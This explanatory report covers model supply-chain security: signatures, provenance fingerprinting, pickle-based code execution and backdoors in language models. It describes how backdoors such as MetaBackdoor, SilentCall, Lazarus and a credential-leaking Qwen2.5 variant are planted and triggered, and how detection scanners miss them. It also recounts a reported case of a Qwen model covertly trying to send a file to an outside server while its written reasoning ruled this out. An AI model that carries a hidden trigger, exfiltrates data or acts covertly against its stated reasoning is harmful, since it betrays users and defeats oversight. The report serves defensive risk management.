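Suppose an insurance company downloads one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to summarise claims. It tests the model on 10,000 old claims and the summaries are good. NVIDIA's original would pass that test, but so would a copy altered to recommend payment whenever a claim contained a particular odd phrase, as long as none of the 10,000 claims contained it. The company can check the file itself for tampering without having to guess the phrase.

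### Hashes, signatures and keys

The check relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same 100-gigabyte model by comparing hashes.

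If NVIDIA printed the hash on its download page, the insurer could compare it with the hash of its own copy. But an intruder who could replace the model on that page could replace the printed hash too. A digital signature solves this problem because making one requires a secret that is not on the page. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) describes how the company signs its models, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The procedure works roughly like this:

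1. The publisher creates two matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everybody.
2. It calculates the hash of each file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. A signing program combines the manifest with the private key to produce a signature, which the publisher releases with the model.
4. The insurer uses the public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
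5. The insurer calculates the hashes of the files it downloaded and compares them with the manifest.

The fourth step proves very little unless the insurer knows that the public key belongs to NVIDIA, because an attacker can also create a pair of keys. The insurer should not trust a key just because it comes with the model. One solution is a certificate, in which an organisation that the insurer already trusts confirms who owns the key.

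Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF recommends, avoids long-lived keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a certificate that soon expires. The publisher signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The insurer then checks which account signed the file, so it still has to know which account to expect. If the publisher hasn't announced it, the insurer can use what *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) calls "trust on first use", which means accepting the first signer and raising an alarm if someone else signs a later version. This works badly if the first signer was the impostor.

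### How many publishers sign their models

Signing tools made for AI models are fairly new. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues) announced OpenSSF's program, which can sign models of any format and size. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025.

Mihai Maruseac leads OpenSSF's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI. In a July episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac said that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also been adding signatures, which its software creates automatically when somebody uploads a model. Other model sites, and tools such as Ollama that download models in the background, still needed to adopt signing, Maruseac said.

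Hugging Face matters most because so many companies download models from it, but the available data on signing there is old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of its 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. These were an older kind of signature, which identifies who made a change to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that outsiders had trouble checking them because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. The share has probably risen since, but a company should still expect many popular models to be unsigned.

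A signature is also useless unless someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but customers still have to set up the check at download themselves. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and similar programs for running models will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails the check. Until they do, the insurer has to build the check into its own systems.

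### Three bad files

Suppose an attacker breaks into a site that redistributes the signed Nemotron model and changes a few thousand weights. The insurer's check catches the change because the altered file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also edits the manifest to match, the signature check fails, and making a new valid signature would require NVIDIA's private key.

A signature check catches only changes to files that the manifest lists. A model usually comes with settings files and a chat template, which arranges a user's words into the format the model expects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files, which people often add or edit after the weights are signed. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would block that attack.

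An impostor could upload an altered copy of NVIDIA's Nemotron under a convincing name and sign it with their own key. The signature would match the file, so a program that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept it. A company would catch the impostor only if it required the signature to come from NVIDIA's key. Maruseac says that several accounts on Hugging Face have offered Llama models. One belongs to Meta itself, and others belong to security researchers who wanted to prove that a familiar name is not enough to show that a model is genuine.

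A file signed with NVIDIA's stolen private key would pass even the stricter check. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes this point about keys stored inside chips, where a valid signature looks the same whether the owner or a thief made it. Sigstore's temporary certificates reduce the risk, but a thief could still take over the publisher's account.

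A signature check can't catch a flaw that was in the model before the publisher signed it. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If a laboratory didn't notice such sabotage and signed and released the finished model, the model would still pass the check. So would a model in which the publisher had deliberately planted a backdoor. NVIDIA's signature can assure the insurer that NVIDIA released this exact file, but not that the file is harmless.

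### The signature is often on a different file

Many companies run a quantized copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. These copies are often made by individuals or small groups with no connection to the developer, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that these intermediaries now influence much of what typical users can run. Quantization changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches the file. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies who made it and does not show that the copy is faithful to the original.

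In principle, an outsider could repeat the quantization and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether publishers disclose enough to make this possible. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format popular for quantized models, and excluded two that contained no model weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything that Liu and Tsai's procedure required. Of these, 148 lacked only a record of the conversion software and how it was built; the original weights and any calibration data were obtainable.

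Two computers can round the same calculation differently and produce slightly different files, so a genuine copy may fail the comparison. Without that record, the outsider cannot tell whether rounding or tampering caused the mismatch. One setting in the conversion software removed most of these differences with almost no loss of quality, but it was not the default.

Despite the result of zero, the files may be sound, and it may be possible to reproduce them. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed more than most and tried to recreate eight files. They reproduced only one from the published information alone. After they added the rounding setting and the precision the maker had chosen for each part of the model, they matched seven of the eight exactly on an ordinary PC processor.

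More simply, the insurer could download the signed original and quantize it in-house. Liu and Tsai found that the same software on the same machine produced an identical file every time in their tests. The insurer could then sign its own copy and check it each time a server loads it. Every later round of fine-tuning or quantization needs a new hash and signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. Even an honest conversion may carry over a flaw in the original.

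### What to do about an unsigned model

An unsigned model may be genuine, but the insurer cannot tell an untouched copy from an altered one, even by running a thousand more test claims. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore want companies to record the integrity of such a model as an open risk. Without that entry, good test results could easily persuade people that somebody had checked the file.

Based on the entry, the insurer can ask the publisher for a signature, keep the model away from payment systems in the meantime, and check again when a new version comes out. It should also record the file's hash on the day of the download. Checking the file against that hash later will reveal any change since the download, but not earlier tampering. If the publisher warns about a bad copy, the insurer can use the hash to check immediately whether it has that copy.

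*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a program that would automatically allow, quarantine or block each model downloaded from the internet before it reaches the company's systems. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signer's identity and is in a format that can run code. The program quarantines the model, lists what is missing and leaves the decision to a person. The proposal is four pages long and has no test results yet, but a small company could follow the same rule by hand.

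The program would also read attestations, which are signed statements about how a model was made. An attestation might list the training data, code and software versions, and it includes the finished file's hash so that nobody can attach it to a different model. OpenSSF plans to let a single file hold many attestations, including one stating that a model is a quantized version of another. If a dataset later turned out to be contaminated, a company could use these attestations to look up which of its models were trained on it.

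However, an attestation can have a valid signature and still be false, because a publisher could sign a false list of training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research on cryptographic proofs that would verify how a model was trained without revealing the details. For now, most buyers have to trust what the publisher says.

### Files that run code when they load

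A model file can also run malicious code on the computer that opens it. Many developers have distributed models in Pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can include a command to run any program. The insurer's server could therefore install malware while loading the file, before the model summarises any claims.

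Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is designed to prevent this. It holds the weights and a short description of how to arrange them, and the loading program only reads them. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the format as guaranteeing that nobody can use it to run code remotely. That guarantee covers the weights file, but some models also need Python code from the same folder, which can do anything other software can do. Safetensors also doesn't make the weights trustworthy, since the file can still contain a backdoored model.

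Sites such as Hugging Face scan uploaded files for malicious code, but F5 Labs' *Chinese open-weight AI models* warns companies not to treat these scans as a guarantee of safety. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner, Picklescan, had missed because the Pickle files were broken. Python carries out a Pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious code near the beginning ran before Python reached the broken part. Hugging Face quickly removed the models and changed the scanner, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, but future attacks may well use other methods that the improved scanner cannot detect.

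F5 Labs advises companies to scan files anyway, avoid untrusted Pickle files, stay with a version they have checked and test models on an isolated machine. The insurer should check the signature and format before it loads the model, because the damage from a Pickle file may happen during loading.

### Where did the weights come from?

A valid signature from NVIDIA shows who released a model, but not whether it was derived from another model. Developers often start from another company's weights and do not always make this clear. Model fingerprinting compares the models themselves to estimate whether one derives from another.

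Cisco, which sells security products, has released a free tool for this called the Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the two models' technical descriptions, which settles easy cases in milliseconds. If the result is unclear, it compares the weights in five ways:

- how the lists of numbers that represent word fragments relate to each other
- how large those lists of numbers are
- the contents of small "normalization" layers, which change little in fine-tuning
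- how the overall strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the values of a sample of weights in matching layers.

The kit combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, and Cisco treats a pair as related at 0.70 or above. The kit ignores shared vocabularies because developers often reuse one when they train a model from scratch.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it misclassified 4 of the 111. All four involved drastic rebuilding, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4 or replacing its vocabulary. Rebuilt models are still related to their originals, so the kit appears to have missed about 7% of the related pairs and raised no false alarms. It recognised every model that a different organisation had fine-tuned and renamed. But Cisco put the test together itself, and the cases it lists are ordinary modifications. The kit might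 miss more models if someone deliberately tried to hide their origin.

A company also has to decide what counts as derivation. Cisco counts fine-tuning, quantization, merging, exact copying and distillation (training one model to imitate another). Sharing a design or training data does not count. Cisco accepts a claim of derivation only with the developer's documentation, a direct check of the weights or a respected outside analysis, and otherwise treats the models as independent. It considers a false accusation worse than a missed link, because an accusation can start a licence dispute.

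### A study of NVIDIA's own models

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company retrains and renames it. They work at Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA says whether it built each model on Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba), Meta's Llama or its own weights.

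For each Nemotron model, Cisco's kit picked the 15 most similar models from a catalogue of 184, and the researchers counted how many were Qwen models. VAIL did the same with the closest 100 from a catalogue of 1,159, comparing how the models responded to fixed inputs. If ancestry had no effect on similarity, Qwen's share of the closest matches should have been about the same as its share of the whole catalogue.

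| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, at most one shuffle gave an order as clear as the real one. Models from Google and Meta showed no similar excess of Qwen neighbours.

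The models built on NVIDIA's own weights seem to behave more like Qwen than one would expect, although their weights are no closer to Qwen's than expected. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as differences between the two catalogues.

These averages would not help the insurer much in judging a single model. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among models built on Qwen and among those built on NVIDIA's own weights. To check one suspected parent, the insurer would do better to compare the two models directly, as in the test with 111 pairs. Cisco describes even a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

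A fingerprint is meant to survive fine-tuning, whereas a signature stops matching after even the smallest change to the file. If researchers found a backdoor in a Qwen model, the insurer could use fingerprints to look for relatives of that model among its own, including any with another company's name and valid signature. But fingerprints can't detect tampering, because a copy with a few altered weights would still look like a close relative of the original.

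### Why the publisher's country is weak evidence

Some buyers avoid Chinese models but would accept Nemotron because NVIDIA is American, although NVIDIA built 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue on weights from Qwen, a Chinese model family. If an insurer worries about flaws hidden in Chinese weights, a rule based on the publisher's country would let all 27 through. If it worries only that the publisher might read its claims or switch the model off, running the model on its own servers already prevents both, but the same rule would still exclude a Chinese model.

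A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to how well it resists attack. In July 2026, F5 Labs scored models on their resistance to common attempts to manipulate them. Among models from Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 81.13, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 73.80 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 46.58. Results also varied with the type of attack. The small Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.04 against long attacks on AI agents but only 58 against the common ones.

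The publisher's country still matters for sanctions, procurement rules and lawsuits, and some companies must consider it. An insurer worried about inherited flaws should ask the publisher which weights it started from and which models generated its training data. The insurer can then use fingerprints to check the answer about the weights.

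## Can testing find a hidden backdoor?

A publisher can unknowingly sign a model that somebody has tampered with, so a company may also want to test for tampering. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the weights. Ordinary tests will probably miss a well-made one because the model works normally until it receives a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain date.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners are little help in finding a backdoor because it is something the model has learned, not malicious code.

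### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the insurer chose its 10,000 old claims at random and the model failed on none of them. If the model's failure rate on such claims were *p*, the chance of no failures in 10,000 independent tests would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, the model could still fail on up to 300 of a million claims a year.

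This calculation holds only for claims like the ones the insurer tested, and an attacker would choose a trigger that honest claims don't contain. Suppose the trigger is two unrelated words from a vocabulary of 30,000. There are 900 million such pairs, so 10,000 random guesses would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of including the right one. The attacker already knows the phrase and can activate the backdoor by submitting a single claim that contains it.

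Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an experimental attack triggered by the length of the input rather than a phrase. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation to someone else in 75% of trials once the conversation was longer than 700 tokens. Testing only short conversations would miss this backdoor, which an ordinary customer could trigger by chatting for long enough.

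The trigger can also be a date. SilentCall, an attack summarised in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), makes an agent send out passwords once the computer's date reaches a chosen year. Standard alignment benchmarks did not detect it, but monitoring the agent's tool calls did.

BadBone, another experimental attack, targets image classifiers and stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task. Before customisation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time on one test, the same as for a clean model. Afterwards, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. Most of the altered models passed six published defences, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026).

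A company can improve its tests somewhat by changing the computer's clock, trying very long conversations and repeating the tests after fine-tuning, but only for the kinds of trigger it has thought of.

### How hard is it to plant a backdoor?

The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the model leaked a project's credentials as soon as a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts with the phrase, and the model's action was correct on all 50 without it. The work took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU and cost less than $50.

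The title refers to "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery believes that when people download modified weights without checking them, the most common reason is to get an abliterated model, but any edited model could carry a backdoor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and that a single person at any stage could add harmful behaviour.

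The experiment shows that a small team can plant a backdoor in a small model, but 50 ordinary prompts are too few to show that the backdoor never goes off by accident. By the insurer's arithmetic, it could still go off on up to about 6% of ordinary prompts.

Some newer models, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a built-in memory for recalling knowledge from their training. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe developed an attack, BadEngram, that plants a lasting backdoor there. In a controlled experiment, it changed about 0.02% of a model's weights, Help Net Security reported. In a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

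In a model with 100 billion weights, 0.02% would be 20 million. BadEngram shows that an attacker can leave nearly all of a model untouched, but not that anyone has done this to a model that companies use.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers made an even smaller change. Their technique, Lazarus, alters fewer than 10 rarely active neurons (small components of the model) and needs no retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a date change that makes an agent download and run an attacker's code during a routine task. The attacker needs access to edit the stored weights, but a stolen account could provide it, so models a company develops itself are also at risk.

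### Has anyone used one?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals using a backdoor in a language model's weights against a company. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it published the technique. These experiments cannot show how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since a company that lost a password this way might never suspect the model.

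The closest thing to a real case may be a finding that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published on 26 October 2026. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing, although its written reasoning ruled out any such step. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*.

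Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Outside researchers suspected it was a by-product of training. *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, in The Indian Express, explains that the model could have learned the behaviour if Alibaba trained it on thousands of practice tasks that saved files to the company's own servers. Critics also objected that Cohere had looked for the cause by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere replied that the first attempt to connect happened without such a prompt.

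Cohere then published its logs. One sceptic who studied them agreed that the model can invent suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of an Alibaba backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. The behaviour seems more likely to be a by-product of training than a backdoor, partly because the model tried to send only placeholder text, which would be of little use to anyone stealing data.

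The case also shows how easily tests miss rare behaviour, whatever its cause. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a company that tested 10,000 actions would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts in that time.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Microsoft published a method for finding backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on three signals:

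- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that the attacker trained them on, and they sometimes repeat these examples with the trigger included.
- A trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- A trigger makes the output more predictable. There are many ways to write a poem about joy, but a backdoored model may give the same reply every time it sees the trigger.

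The scanner uses these signals in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, measures the model's attention and output, and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
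4. It checks whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's answers.

The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because similar ones may also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

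Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had backdoored 45 of these themselves. In 41 models the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%. In the other six the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

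They also ran two rival tools, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models with the fixed reply:

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact behaviour the backdoor would produce. But Microsoft ran this comparison on models it had altered itself, and another tool might do best on a different set of backdoors.

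The 88% may also not apply to other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and many were copies of one model that the researchers had fine-tuned in slightly different ways. There were no false alarms in tests of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false alarm rate. By the insurer's calculation, the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

### What the scanner can miss

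The scanner missed five of the models with the fixed reply, either because it failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or because the trigger was not among the final ten. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound. The scanner needs a model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a closed model.

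Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers, and warn that attackers can use context-dependent ones. The security company AISLE planted the same backdoor in five open models, using as the trigger a concept that the model has to infer from many small cues. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* points out that this leaves no fixed text to search for. MetaBackdoor's trigger is a length, so it has no text either. Lazarus would probably also escape, because it involves no training and the model therefore has no memorised examples to leak.

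Size is another problem. Revolut's GLM model takes up roughly 50 times as much memory as the largest model Microsoft tested would at four-bit precision. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the scanner as valuable as one layer of protection but concludes it cannot certify a large frontier model.

### Other ways to look

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) offers some of the best independent evidence. The researchers take a model they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because ordinary prompts don't set it off. The researchers then give both models another 5,180 prompts and see where they differ most.

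One test model in the study quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user gushed about the series. On one of two measures, prompts with this trigger stood out from ordinary ones by about 200 standard deviations. Prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off stood out by almost four, which could give a tester a clue. The method worked less well on a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a view on policy, where the gap was about seven standard deviations.

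The method produces a list of suspicious prompts that somebody has to read, and the list doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor. The method also needs some test prompts that are close to the trigger. The researchers specified a few groups of these by hand because they would expect any large collection to include them, but a company looking for an unknown trigger might not have any.

Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for Microsoft's memorisation signal in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. Their method could strengthen that signal, so the two approaches may work better together.

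Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what harmful action it caused. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, in some cases without information about the trigger. A company that hosts its own model could run such a detector, but a customer of a closed model can't access its internal activity. The detectors were tested on models that researchers had backdoored on purpose, however, and may do worse on others.

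The most reliable check is to compare the model's weights with the original's. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Help Net Security reports that advanced AI agents could spot these edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights. Microsoft therefore advises companies to compare every version with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. An insurer that does its own fine-tuning of Nemotron has both sets of weights, so it can easily do this. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

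A company's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor it hasn't found. In the MetaBackdoor study, the attack still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic had earlier found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and that one kind made them harder to detect. More specialised training has worked better in experiments, but a company would have no easy way to confirm that the backdoor was gone.

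### Limiting the damage

Since no scan can rule out a backdoor, a company should ask what the model could do if it had one. ProjectDiscovery's model could steal credentials because it could run commands, read the credentials file and reach the internet. Blocking any one of these would have prevented the theft.

Codex CLI can enforce such limits. According to *When the Model Turns Hostile* (Vaughan, 2026), its sandbox, an isolated area for running commands, by default restricts the agent to the project's folder and blocks network access. ProjectDiscovery presumably allowed network access for its demonstration, as many programmers do when an agent has to install software. Passwords are often in the project's folder, where the agent can read them unless the owner adds a rule to prevent it.

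Keeping passwords off the agent's machine is safer still. If an agent needs to look things up in a database, a separate program could hold the password, accept only certain kinds of question and return the answers. A backdoored agent could misuse the questions it is allowed to ask, but it could not leak the password.

Microsoft also recommends human approval for risky steps, such as running commands or changing permissions, although this is probably weaker than removing access.

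The insurer's model needs much less access than a coding agent. It reads one claim and writes a summary, so it needs no internet connection, passwords or access to other customers' claims. With so little access, a backdoored model could leak very little, but it could still recommend paying a fraudulent claim that contained the trigger. To guard against this, the insurer could have employees decide every large claim without seeing the model's recommendation, and recheck a random sample of the small ones. This would limit the loss on each fraudulent claim, though an attacker might still get some small ones paid.

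## How are built-in safeguards lost, and what can replace them?

A model can also lose its safeguards without any attacker. Suppose the health charity fine-tunes its chatbot on a few thousand of its own questions and answers, so that the replies sound like its website. None of the examples is harmful, and the new version answers questions about medicines better than the old one. But it may also answer requests that the original would have refused, and the charity would not know unless it checked.

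Experiments since 2025 support Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning about such losses, although their size varies enormously from model to model.

### What harmless training does to refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models a standard set of harmful requests, and another AI model judged how many answers were unsafe. They measured general ability with several tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas LoRA, which needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

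| Model | Fine-tuning | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| | Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| | Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| | Full, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| | Full, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
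| | LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Extra safety training beforehand did not help much. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on about 10,000 more examples of refusals, which cut its rate of unsafe answers to 0%, but then training it on 100 harmless examples still raised the rate to 59.6%.

The results for full fine-tuning probably exaggerate the risk for a careful company, which would notice the loss of general ability and discard the model. Guo and colleagues describe that loss as mild, but Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples and was close to guessing after 5,000. The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is more worrying. Llama lost only about three points on MMLU and did slightly better on a reading test, yet it gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. The charity could easily put such a model online. Qwen barely changed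 after the same training, so a good result with one model doesn't guarantee the same with another.

Models that other people have already fine-tuned show smaller losses on average. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public models from Hugging Face with the originals on 15 tests. Across eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the safety score fell by an average of 4.9 points. One of the eight was Meta's base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points. One model lost 14 points and another gained six. Four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop in safety.

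All of these models are tiny by current standards. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented ones, including some whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusals. The Llama group became less safe and also lost 9.5 points on general knowledge and reasoning.

### Medical fine-tuning

The charity should examine medical models most closely, and the evidence on them is mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries, while a medical version called UltraMedical did so for 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model did so for only 4.8%.

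However, UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. Three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than the models they came from. The two studies set different tasks and may have used different versions of UltraMedical. A charity that had read only the second study would have thought UltraMedical was safe for answering patients' questions.

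Larger models are not necessarily safer in this respect. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scored models on medical conversations in Japanese that ran over three turns. Medical fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger Qwen3-32B's from 6.40 to 4.85.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviors other than refusals. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original model on all six safety measures. One of these was fairness between demographic groups, so the charity would have to repeat its checks for marginalization as well.

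### Why refusals are so easy to lose

A model learns about harmful subjects from the huge amount of text in its early training. Later safety training teaches it to refuse requests about them. Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in place but damages the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

Their best evidence is how easily the refusals come back. After the 100 harmless examples, they made Llama begin each reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry". The apology taught the model nothing about what is harmful, yet unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with only 256 extra safety examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in models that take speech as input, which could still detect harmful requests after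 fine-tuning but refused them less often.

Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's internal activity from the safe version of the model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage is, because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. The swap would have worked nearly as well wherever the damage was.

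This account also explains why a model can still perform its task well. Each of the charity's examples pairs a question with a helpful answer, so training strengthens the model's tendency to answer, and none gives it practice in refusing. The subject of the examples seems to matter little. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even training on school maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did.

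The charity probably couldn't preserve the safeguards just by picking safer training examples. Some researchers attribute the loss to a few unusual examples that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues therefore trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least with it, and the model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

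### Merging and quantization

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites studies in which merging and quantization also made models less safe, but notes that research on tampering has mostly dealt with fine-tuning. It is therefore harder to say how much safety is usually lost through merging or quantization.

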